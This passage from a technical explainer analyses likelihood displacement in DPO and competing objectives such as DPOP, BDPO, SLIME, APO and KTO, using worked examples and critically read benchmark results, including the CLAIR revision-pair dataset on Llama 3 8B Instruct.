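The difference between the two changes is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is positive unless the gradients are equal, so the margin grows. But the preferred answer's log-probability falls whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The overlap is then 1.6, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected answer's by −2.4. With no overlap, the preferred answer's would have risen by 1. The fall requires that the gradients point in similar directions and that the rejected answer's gradient is the longer one.

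Probabilities sum to one, so when the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. A gradient step against one token lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the last is rejected. A step of size 1 on the scores changes the probabilities to about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The top token gains about ten percentage points, but less than one comes from the rejected token. The rest comes from the two middle tokens, which no annotator had marked as bad. If the preferred answer needs the second token, the step pushes down that answer's probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect.

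Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this effect in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where they trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on human preferences between dialogue answers. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9, making them roughly 150,000 times less likely. It lowered the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.4, so the margin between the two still grew by 14.5. The log-probability of the model's own most likely output rose by 5.9.

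### Smaug and pairs that differ by a few tokens

Pal and colleagues described the problem in *Smaug* (2024). *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites this as one of several papers that attribute the problem to pairs whose two answers are similar. Many such pairs occur in worked mathematics. For example, one solution might read "12 × 3 = 36, so the shop sold 36 pens", and the other "12 × 3 = 38, so the shop sold 38 pens".

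The tokens before the first difference have the same context in both answers, so their contributions to the loss cancel. Where the answers differ, DPO raises the probability of "36" and lowers that of "38", as intended. But it can also lower the probability of the shared words that follow in the preferred answer. Raising a token's score by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is its current probability. Suppose the model gives "sold" a probability of 0.9 after the correct result and 0.6 after the wrong one. DPO then pushes the score of "sold" up with strength 0.1 in the first context and down with strength 0.4 in the second. The contexts are almost the same, so the model computes both scores from almost the same internal state, and the net push is about −0.3 in both. If this happens at dozens of shared tokens, the losses can outweigh the gain at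 "36" and make the preferred answer less likely.

Pal and colleagues' remedy was DPO-Positive (DPOP), which adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda\max(0, -\hat r_w)\big)\Big]$$

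In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −42 and −41, the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.6, and DPO's loss is 0.513, lower than at the start of training. With λ = 5, DPOP subtracts 1 from the margin, and the loss rises to 1.037. Relative to the downward push on the rejected answer, the upward push on the preferred answer is now six times as strong as in DPO. In the gradient example above, that would turn the preferred answer's change from −0.6 to +4.4.

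Once the preferred answer is back at its starting probability, the penalty disappears and DPOP is the same as DPO. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can then still approach its minimum just by making the rejected answer less likely. They trained a tiny network on four prompts with four possible answers each. DPOP kept the preferred answers from becoming less likely, but in one case it barely raised the preferred answer's probability, while answers outside the training pairs became more likely. The objection looks weaker in their test on a real language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, where DPOP made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and stayed close to the reference model.

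### Similar internal representations

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that it doesn't require long answers or a large dataset. They trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. They call this displacement benign because the probability shifted largely to variants such as lower-case "yes", which hardly change the answer's meaning.

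The drop in the preferred answer's probability was harmful when the two answers meant similar things. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Razin and colleagues call this catastrophic displacement. It also occurred in base models without SFT, and when DPO's loss was replaced with IPO's squared loss. Earlier explanations, such as limited model capacity or conflicts between training examples, therefore cannot fully account for it.

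One explanation starts from the vector that a model stores for each output token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For example, suppose the vectors have only two entries, the first for negation, and "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 2). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is (0, 2), whose negation entry is zero. Adding this difference to the hidden state raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 4.

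For longer answers, the hidden states themselves also matter. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This is the earlier condition for a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred answers became more likely in low-scoring groups and less likely in high-scoring ones, with larger falls at higher scores. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, which makes $H_l$ larger.

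Edit distance, the measure of textual similarity that Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the fall. This is evidence against textual similarity as a general explanation, but it is weaker evidence about near-identical solutions like the two above, because UltraFeedback's answers come from different models and few pairs are likely to be near-copies.

Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most such requests and sampled two answers from each model for every prompt. A judge model labelled the answers, and refusals counted as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model ranked them. On these prompts, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" to "Never". Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell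 from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than this did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. This filtering discards at least 85% of the pairs, though a developer could avoid much of the problem by not pairing two refusals.

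The problem also occurs in reinforcement learning, because GRPO, like DPO, lowers the probability of wrong answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose or even fell. In models trained to use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes this to wrong answers whose internal representations resemble those of correct answers, or to which the model already assigns low probability.

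### Limiting the push on the rejected answer

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss, as work on reasoning often does, but the term's weight is hard to set. Cho and colleagues point out that with β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes the preferred answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. DPO's push also fades as the margin grows, while the SFT term's does not. When they trained with this combination on a small sample of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs (passes through the data), it pushed the probability of the preferred answers towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference model.

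Their own method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), changes the rejected answer's part of the loss instead. It replaces the model's probability for that answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log\sigma\bigg(\hat r_w - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\bigg)\bigg]$$

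The rejected answer's probability under the mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times its probability under the reference model, however unlikely the policy makes it. With λ = 0.5, the downward push on the rejected answer starts at half the strength of the upward push on the preferred one, and falls to about 5% of it once the rejected answer's log-probability under the policy has dropped by 3.

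The same floor limits how far the preferred answer's probability can fall. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)$ never falls below its own. Since the denominator can shrink only to $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, the preferred answer must keep at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability, or half of it when λ = 0.5. This guarantee applies to training on a single pair, because in a large dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

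Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval after training on UltraFeedback, and on GSM8K after training on a set of reasoning pairs. For IFEval, they averaged the strict and loose scores.

| Objective | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

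BDPO scored highest each time, but the gaps are small. Cho and colleagues trained each model only once, and the sampling error is about two points on IFEval and just over one on GSM8K. BDPO plausibly has a real advantage over DPO, because it led in all three columns and at every λ they tried. Its lead over DPOP on GSM8K could be chance. The results also don't show that displacement did much harm on these tasks, since plain DPO was never more than 2.5 points behind.

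SLIME, the objective that Afanasyev and Iov propose, has no reference model and treats the two answers separately. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ again the average log-probabilities per token, and Δ their difference, its loss for one pair is

$$-\lambda_w a_w \;+\; \lambda_l\,\overline{\text{softplus}(-\log p_t-\delta)^{\,q}} \;+\; \lambda_d \max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big)$$

The first term is SFT on the preferred answer. The second averages a penalty over the rejected answer's tokens, where $p_t$ is a token's probability and softplus$(z) = \log(1+e^z)$. With the published settings (λ$_l$ = 0.1, δ = 1.25, $q$ = 2.5), the penalty is about 0.01 for a token at probability 0.5 and about 2.1 for a token at 0.01. This discourages the model from driving the probability of ordinary words towards zero merely because a rejected answer contains them. The third term widens the gap between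 the answers and is zero once Δ reaches $m_h$, set at 1.5.

Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for which a model scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 5.49 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.93 |
| | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
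| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 6.15 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME clearly beat DPO on MT-Bench, but the differences on Arena-Hard were within the error margins, with DPO ahead on Llama. Removing the SFT term lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score by 0.94 points, more than removing any other part. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the SFT term, which could also be added to DPO. Afanasyev and Iov did not compare SLIME with DPO plus an SFT term, and they did not test mathematics or checkable instructions.

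Mouiche and Bahi compared how several other remedies changed the preferred answer's log-likelihood on Pythia-410M. More SFT beforehand made little difference (−12.2, against −11.9 for plain DPO). IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, reduced the fall to −1.0. Their own method multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor that shrinks once that answer's typical token probability drops below about 10%. With this method, the preferred answer's log-likelihood rose by 1.2. These results don't show whether the models wrote better answers.

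### When a falling likelihood does harm

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that preferred answers ought to become less likely under DPO. Averaged over answers drawn from the reference model, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Any change to the model makes the KL divergence positive, which lowers this average. Developers often run SFT on the preferred answers first. This makes those answers typical of the reference model, so their likelihood should fall too. In a summarisation experiment, the likelihood of the preferred answers did fall after such SFT, but without it their implicit rewards stayed above zero.

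This makes some decline unsurprising, but it does not determine the size of the decline or which answers will gain probability. A decline can be desirable if the model already writes better answers than the preferred ones in the data, and the anchored objective APO-down is designed to lower their probability.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the point where the decline starts to make answers worse. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two other objectives, and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other models. The models did best when they gave the preferred answers a moderate likelihood rather than the highest. Models whose likelihoods fell slightly tended to produce more varied output and better answers to open-ended prompts, but those that kept higher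 likelihoods recalled facts better.

They also found a warning sign in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Under DPO, this entropy rose at first as probability spread over more alternatives. It later fell as probability concentrated on tokens outside the preferred answers, and quality often began to decline at about the same time. Under a third objective, a hinge loss, entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was instead that the ten tokens together lost probability to the thousands of others.

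The length of training matters for the same reason. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries for up to four epochs. They compared DPO with their own objective, SquaredPO, which divides β by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its reference probability. If a preferred answer falls to half its reference probability, its β doubles, which helps resist a further fall. The table gives win rates against the original model.

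| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

After one epoch of DPO, many preferred answers had already become less likely, with no visible harm. But over 99% of those answers became even less likely in each later epoch, and by the fourth the model was much worse than before training. SquaredPO avoided this damage but hardly improved on the original model at any point.

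Whether a drop in the preferred answer's probability does harm also depends on the task. An open question has many good answers, so the lost probability can go to another good one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes that few answers to a mathematical problem are correct, so the drop is more likely to do harm there.

DPO can harm a model even when the preferred answers stay about as likely as before. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs about company filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss combined with an SFT term. The likelihood of the preferred answers stayed almost exactly the same, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Accuracy barely changed on extracting details from filings, but it fell by 3.5 points on writing tool calls and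 by 30 points on a task that required the model to reply with one of five category labels. The preference data consisted mostly of long prose answers and contained no such labels.

Yuan did not run a comparison without the SFT term, so the term may still have prevented a worse result. The log-likelihood of the correct answers to the test questions was more informative than that of the preferred answers in training. It fell by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for labels. Accuracy also fell least for extraction and most for labels.

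## Anchored preference optimisation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Remedies such as DPOP assume that the preferred answer should become more likely, or at least no less likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that this depends on how good the model already is, because the preferred answer in a pair may be worse than what the model would write itself. If the preferred answers in a dataset deserve about 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own answers 9, making the preferred answers more likely could make the model worse.

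This can easily happen with real data, such as when a developer trains Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. By their estimate, models that rank below Llama 3 8B Instruct in Chatbot Arena wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in that dataset.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (journal version 2025) proposed anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that specify whether each answer should become more or less likely. They also proposed CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), a way of making pairs of answers that differ mainly in quality.

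### APO-zero and APO-down

APO-zero is meant for data whose preferred answers are better than the model's own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\,\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

APO-down is meant for data whose preferred answers are worse than the model's own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Both losses start at zero and can approach −1. The APO-zero loss approaches −1 only if the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model and the rejected one becomes less likely. The APO-down loss does so only if both become less likely, the rejected one by more.

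With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$, the gradients of the losses are

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\beta\,\big[\delta(\hat r_w)\,g_w - \delta(\hat r_l)\,g_l\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \beta\,\delta(\hat r_w)\,g_w - \beta\,\delta(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

The function δ peaks at 0.25 at zero and falls to 0.105 at ±2 and 0.018 at ±4. DPO always gives the upward push on the preferred answer the same weight as the downward push on the rejected one. APO-zero weights the two pushes separately, and each weakens as that answer's probability moves away from its starting value.

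At the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero, APO-zero's gradient is exactly half of DPO's. The first step therefore goes in the same direction under either loss, and APO-zero does not yet prevent displacement. In the earlier example, the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8. If these gradients stayed constant, DPO would keep lowering the preferred answer's probability throughout training. Under APO-zero, the rejected answer's reward would move further from zero than the preferred answer's, so its weight would shrink faster. The preferred answer's probability would start to recover once its weight was 1.6 times the rejected answer's. With β = 0.1, this would happen after the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by about 3.

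APO-down initially pushes down only the rejected answer, because its two terms for the preferred answer cancel. As the margin grows, $\delta(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$ shrinks, so APO-down starts to push the preferred answer down too. It pushes the preferred answer back up if that answer's implicit reward has fallen by more than the margin. If the two answers could move independently, the preferred one would therefore end up falling about half as far as the rejected one.

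### Two models with the same DPO loss

In the worked example from the first section, the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35. After training, model A gives them −38 and −37. Suppose another model, B, gives them −50 and −49. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.2 for A, and −1.0 and −1.4 for B. The margin is 0.4 in both cases.

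| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, log-probability | −38 | −50 |
| Rejected answer, log-probability | −37 | −49 |
| DPO loss | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| APO-zero loss | −0.100 | −0.071 |
| APO-down loss | −0.049 | −0.330 |

DPO gives the two models the same loss. APO-zero gives a lower loss to A, which has made the preferred answer more likely, while APO-down gives a lower loss to B.

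The preferred answer is about 22,000 times less likely under model B than under the reference model, but B still counts as an improvement under APO-zero because its loss is below the starting value of zero. Under DPOP with λ = 5, B's loss would be 4.61, far above the starting value of 0.693. APO-zero therefore encourages changes in the intended direction but doesn't enforce them. The weight on B's preferred answer is 0.197, compared with 0.159 on its rejected answer, so the extra upward push is modest, and it would shrink if the preferred answer became much less likely still.

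### KTO, a relative of APO-zero

The fading weights come from an earlier objective, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to train on answers that people had marked as good or bad, without pairing them. It is named after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory. According to that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them.

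KTO uses the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model as the reference point. With default weights, the loss is $1-\sigma(\hat r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL})$ for a good answer and $1-\sigma(\beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \hat r)$ for a bad one. If training raises a good answer's reward only by changing the model's behaviour in general, the KL term rises too and the loss hardly improves. Computing the divergence exactly would require new samples from the model, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt.

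They trained the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback for one epoch and tested it on GSM8K.

| Objective | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 |
| DPO | 40.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 |
| KTO without the KL term | 49.5 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 |

The largest drop came from adding DPO's logarithm, which keeps a large weight on a good answer even when that answer has become much less likely. Without the logarithm, the weight fades. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this makes KTO ignore mislabelled examples, but they acknowledge that it may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

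All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test on 200 questions. If so, the sampling error is about 3.5 points, so the effect of the KL term could be chance, but KTO's lead over DPO is probably still real. That lead doesn't extend to chat. KTO is 2 to 9 points behind DPO in the AlpacaEval 2 results that *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists for four models.

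D'Oosterlinck and colleagues adapted KTO to preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\,\sigma(\hat r_w - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}) - \sigma(\beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \hat r_l)$$

Because $\sigma(-z) = 1-\sigma(z)$, setting the KL term to zero turns this expression into APO-zero minus 1, and the constant doesn't affect training. APO-zero is therefore the paired form of KTO with the reference point fixed at zero. When the KL term is positive, the preferred answer's likelihood has to rise further before its gradient starts to shrink, while the rejected answer may become somewhat more likely than at the start.

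This relationship helps explain why Ethayarajh and colleagues could skip SFT before KTO on Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters, whereas models trained with DPO alone rambled and invented whole conversations. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that KTO already raises the likelihood of good answers, which SFT would otherwise do. They add that raising this likelihood is harmful if the model already writes better answers than the data contains.

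### CLAIR and three comparison datasets

CLAIR is meant to remove differences in length, tone and layout between the preferred and rejected answers, because training can use these differences to widen the margin between the two without improving the model's answers. The model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model, here GPT-4 Turbo, revises it. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision the preferred one.

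D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer" by making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while copying everything that needed no correction. GPT-4 Turbo explained its planned changes before writing the revision. In one example, it kept the outline of an answer about restaurants in Paris and corrected the number of restaurants from two to three. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much, which usually happened because GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task.

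The four datasets were made from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After filtering, the on-policy dataset had about 32,000 pairs and the others about 29,000 each. Overlap is the percentage of distinct tokens in a pair of answers that appear in both.

| Dataset | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's own answer | 43.1 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two answers by Llama | The worse one | 39.1 |
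| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers by other models | The worse one | 18.1 |
| Stronger Preferred | A new answer by GPT-4 Turbo | Llama's own answer | 24.4 |

Stronger Preferred is the control for CLAIR. GPT-4 Turbo generates the preferred answers in both datasets, but for Stronger Preferred it is not given Llama's answer. If CLAIR worked only because GPT-4 Turbo's answers are better than Llama's, Stronger Preferred should work about as well.

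CLAIR pairs resemble the nearly identical solutions to which Smaug attributes displacement, although the answers in a CLAIR pair overlap by only 43%. CLAIR might therefore be a harder dataset for DPO than for an objective that keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer.

### The test and the main results

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each dataset with DPO, KTO-pair, APO-zero and APO-down, and with SFT on the preferred answers. They trained for 18 epochs in each of the 20 runs and tested the model after every epoch. All runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that decayed to zero, and all but SFT used β = 0.1.

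The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers from 16 existing benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks whether the tested model's reply agrees with the known answer. MixEval-Hard's ranking of models correlates at 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's. Before further training, Llama scored 41.45 on the June 2024 version and 40.5 on the August 2024 version, which has different questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 17 points higher than Llama on the June version.

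The table gives the change in score at each run's best checkpoint, with the June figure first and the August figure second.

| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / 5.05 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| KTO-pair | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.20 / 2.25 |
| SFT | 0.95 / 2.70 | 0.65 / 4.20 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
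| APO-zero | 7.65 / 5.95 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.80 / 4.65 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 / −1.20 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

On the June questions, APO-zero trained on CLAIR had the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. DPO trained on the same pairs gained only 0.55 points. On the August questions, however, APO-zero gained 5.95 points and DPO 5.05. An APO objective had the best result on every dataset except Stronger Preferred, where SFT beat all four contrastive objectives on both sets of questions.

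D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the implicit rewards on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. APO-zero kept the rewards of both answers highest, and APO-down drove them lowest. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps, as expected from their gradients, which start in the same direction. It then behaved more like APO-down. On CLAIR, the rejected answers were still more likely than the preferred ones after training, even though the margin had grown and APO-zero had raised the test score. Presumably, GPT-4 Turbo's wording in the preferred answers was so unusual for Llama that no reasonable amount of training would have made them more likely than the rejected ones.

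### How much of the gain comes from choosing the best checkpoint

Each headline figure comes from the checkpoint, out of 18, that scored highest on the test itself. If the scores varied only by chance, the best of 18 would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation across checkpoints was between 1 and 2 points in most runs, so picking the best one could by itself add roughly 2 to 4 points. The effect is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, but a developer without access to the test questions could not have made the same choice.

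The averages over all checkpoints avoid this problem. They are again for June and August.

| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.68 / 2.77 | 0.56 / 2.71 | −0.74 / 2.85 |
| APO-zero | 2.93 / 4.39 | 0.02 / 2.19 | −1.99 / 1.26 |
| APO-down | −5.22 / −3.61 | 1.60 / 3.06 | 0.64 / 3.52 |

On CLAIR, APO-zero led DPO by 4.6 points on the June version and 1.6 on the August version. At the best checkpoints, the leads were 7.1 and 0.9 points. APO-zero was ahead in all four comparisons, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

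The comparison between APO-zero and APO-down is better evidence for the premise. On CLAIR, where the preferred answers should be better than Llama's own, APO-zero averaged 8.2 points more than APO-down on the June questions and 8.0 more on the August questions. On the off-policy pairs, where most of the preferred answers came from weaker models, APO-down averaged 2.6 and 2.3 points more. The order reversed as predicted, and for each dataset the gap was nearly the same on both sets of questions.

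The results for on-policy pairs fit the premise less well. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues expected APO-zero to do better on these pairs, since the better of two Llama answers should be slightly above the model's average. APO-zero had the higher maximum, but APO-down had the higher average on both sets of questions. The premise is little help in choosing between the two objectives when the preferred answers are about as good as the model's own.

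Another comparison in the paper shows how uncertain the gap between APO-zero and DPO is. APO-zero is a pointwise objective, meaning that its loss adds a separate term for each answer, so splitting every pair into two examples should barely change the average gradient direction. Yet on CLAIR the unpaired version averaged −1.49 in June and 1.13 in August, about 4.4 and 3.3 points below the paired version. One possible reason is that the gradients from text shared by two answers mostly cancel when both answers are in the same training step, but not when they are in different steps. Another is ordinary variation between runs, which would then be about as large as APO-zero's lead over DPO in June and twice its lead in August.

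The shared settings may also have affected the ranking. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO, and DPO's chat score depended heavily on β in tests by Qu and colleagues. The 20 runs therefore do not show which objective would perform best if each were trained at its own best setting. Training for 18 epochs may have hurt DPO, whose results got worse with every additional epoch in the summarisation experiment by Pipano and colleagues.

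### Why imitation won on Stronger Preferred

Under the premise, APO-zero should suit Stronger Preferred better than APO-down, because GPT-4 Turbo's new answers should be better than Llama's own. In June, APO-zero beat APO-down on Stronger Preferred but still lowered the score. The premise can help a developer choose between APO-zero and APO-down, but not decide whether a contrastive objective is worth using at all.

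D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the failure to irrelevant differences within the pairs. In every pair, Llama wrote the rejected answer and GPT-4 Turbo the preferred one. The model can therefore reduce a contrastive loss by moving away from anything typical of Llama's writing, including harmless habits. SFT only makes GPT-4 Turbo's answers more likely and has no term that lowers the likelihood of the rejected ones.

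SFT worked better with the new answers (gains of 2.45 and 5.05) than with the revisions (0.95 and 2.70), but APO-zero worked far better with the revisions. A developer who ranked the datasets by SFT results would have chosen the wrong one for APO-zero, so dataset and objective have to be tested together.

The contrast between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred supports the claim that closely matched pairs help. But the on-policy pairs had almost as much overlap as CLAIR without using any text by GPT-4 Turbo, and their best August result was only 0.6 points lower. They did better than CLAIR on AlpacaEval 2, for which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues averaged the two checkpoints with the highest MixEval-Hard scores. APO-down on the on-policy pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for APO-zero on CLAIR. The advantage of having GPT-4 Turbo revise answers, rather than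 choose between the model's own, is thus clear only on the June questions.

Some of the printed figures may be wrong. For SFT on the off-policy pairs, the June average (−1.63) is higher than the June maximum (−1.95), which is impossible. On Stronger Preferred, APO-zero's average fell from −2.72 in June to −12.02 in August, while APO-down's rose from −12.51 to 0.16. The average of every other run rose by 1.5 to 5.7 points. The August results of APO-zero and APO-down may have been swapped, especially since APO-down's answers on this dataset had grown by about 10,000 characters, a sign of a damaged model. Neither error would change the results on CLAIR.

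### What the gain consists of

MixEval-Hard includes reasoning questions, but few are mathematical. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues broke down the June scores of the best model from each dataset. The three largest sources, TriviaQA, MMLU and DROP, account for two thirds of the questions. TriviaQA and MMLU test factual knowledge, and DROP tests reading comprehension that often involves counting or arithmetic.

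| Source of questions | Number | Before | APO-zero, CLAIR | APO-zero, on-policy | APO-down, off-policy | SFT, Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 267 | 34.3 | 49.2 | 42.4 | 43.7 | 39.8 |
| MMLU | 231 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| DROP | 167 | 50.2 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 58.9 |
| GSM8K | 22 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 63.2 | 84.1 |
| MATH | 16 | 47.5 | 63.7 | 51.3 | 58.8 | 73.1 |

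TriviaQA alone contributed about 4 of the 7.65 points that APO-zero gained when trained on CLAIR. All four models improved on TriviaQA but got worse on MMLU. If training had taught them new facts, both scores would probably have risen. It seems more likely that training changed how the models answer, such as how readily they commit to an answer or how they present it.

All four also improved on GSM8K and MATH, with SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers ahead of APO-zero on CLAIR. The comparison uses only 38 questions, too few to rank the methods, but there is no sign that training on contrasting pairs works better than imitation for mathematics. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test checkable instructions, so their results don't show whether APO improves instruction following in the strict sense.

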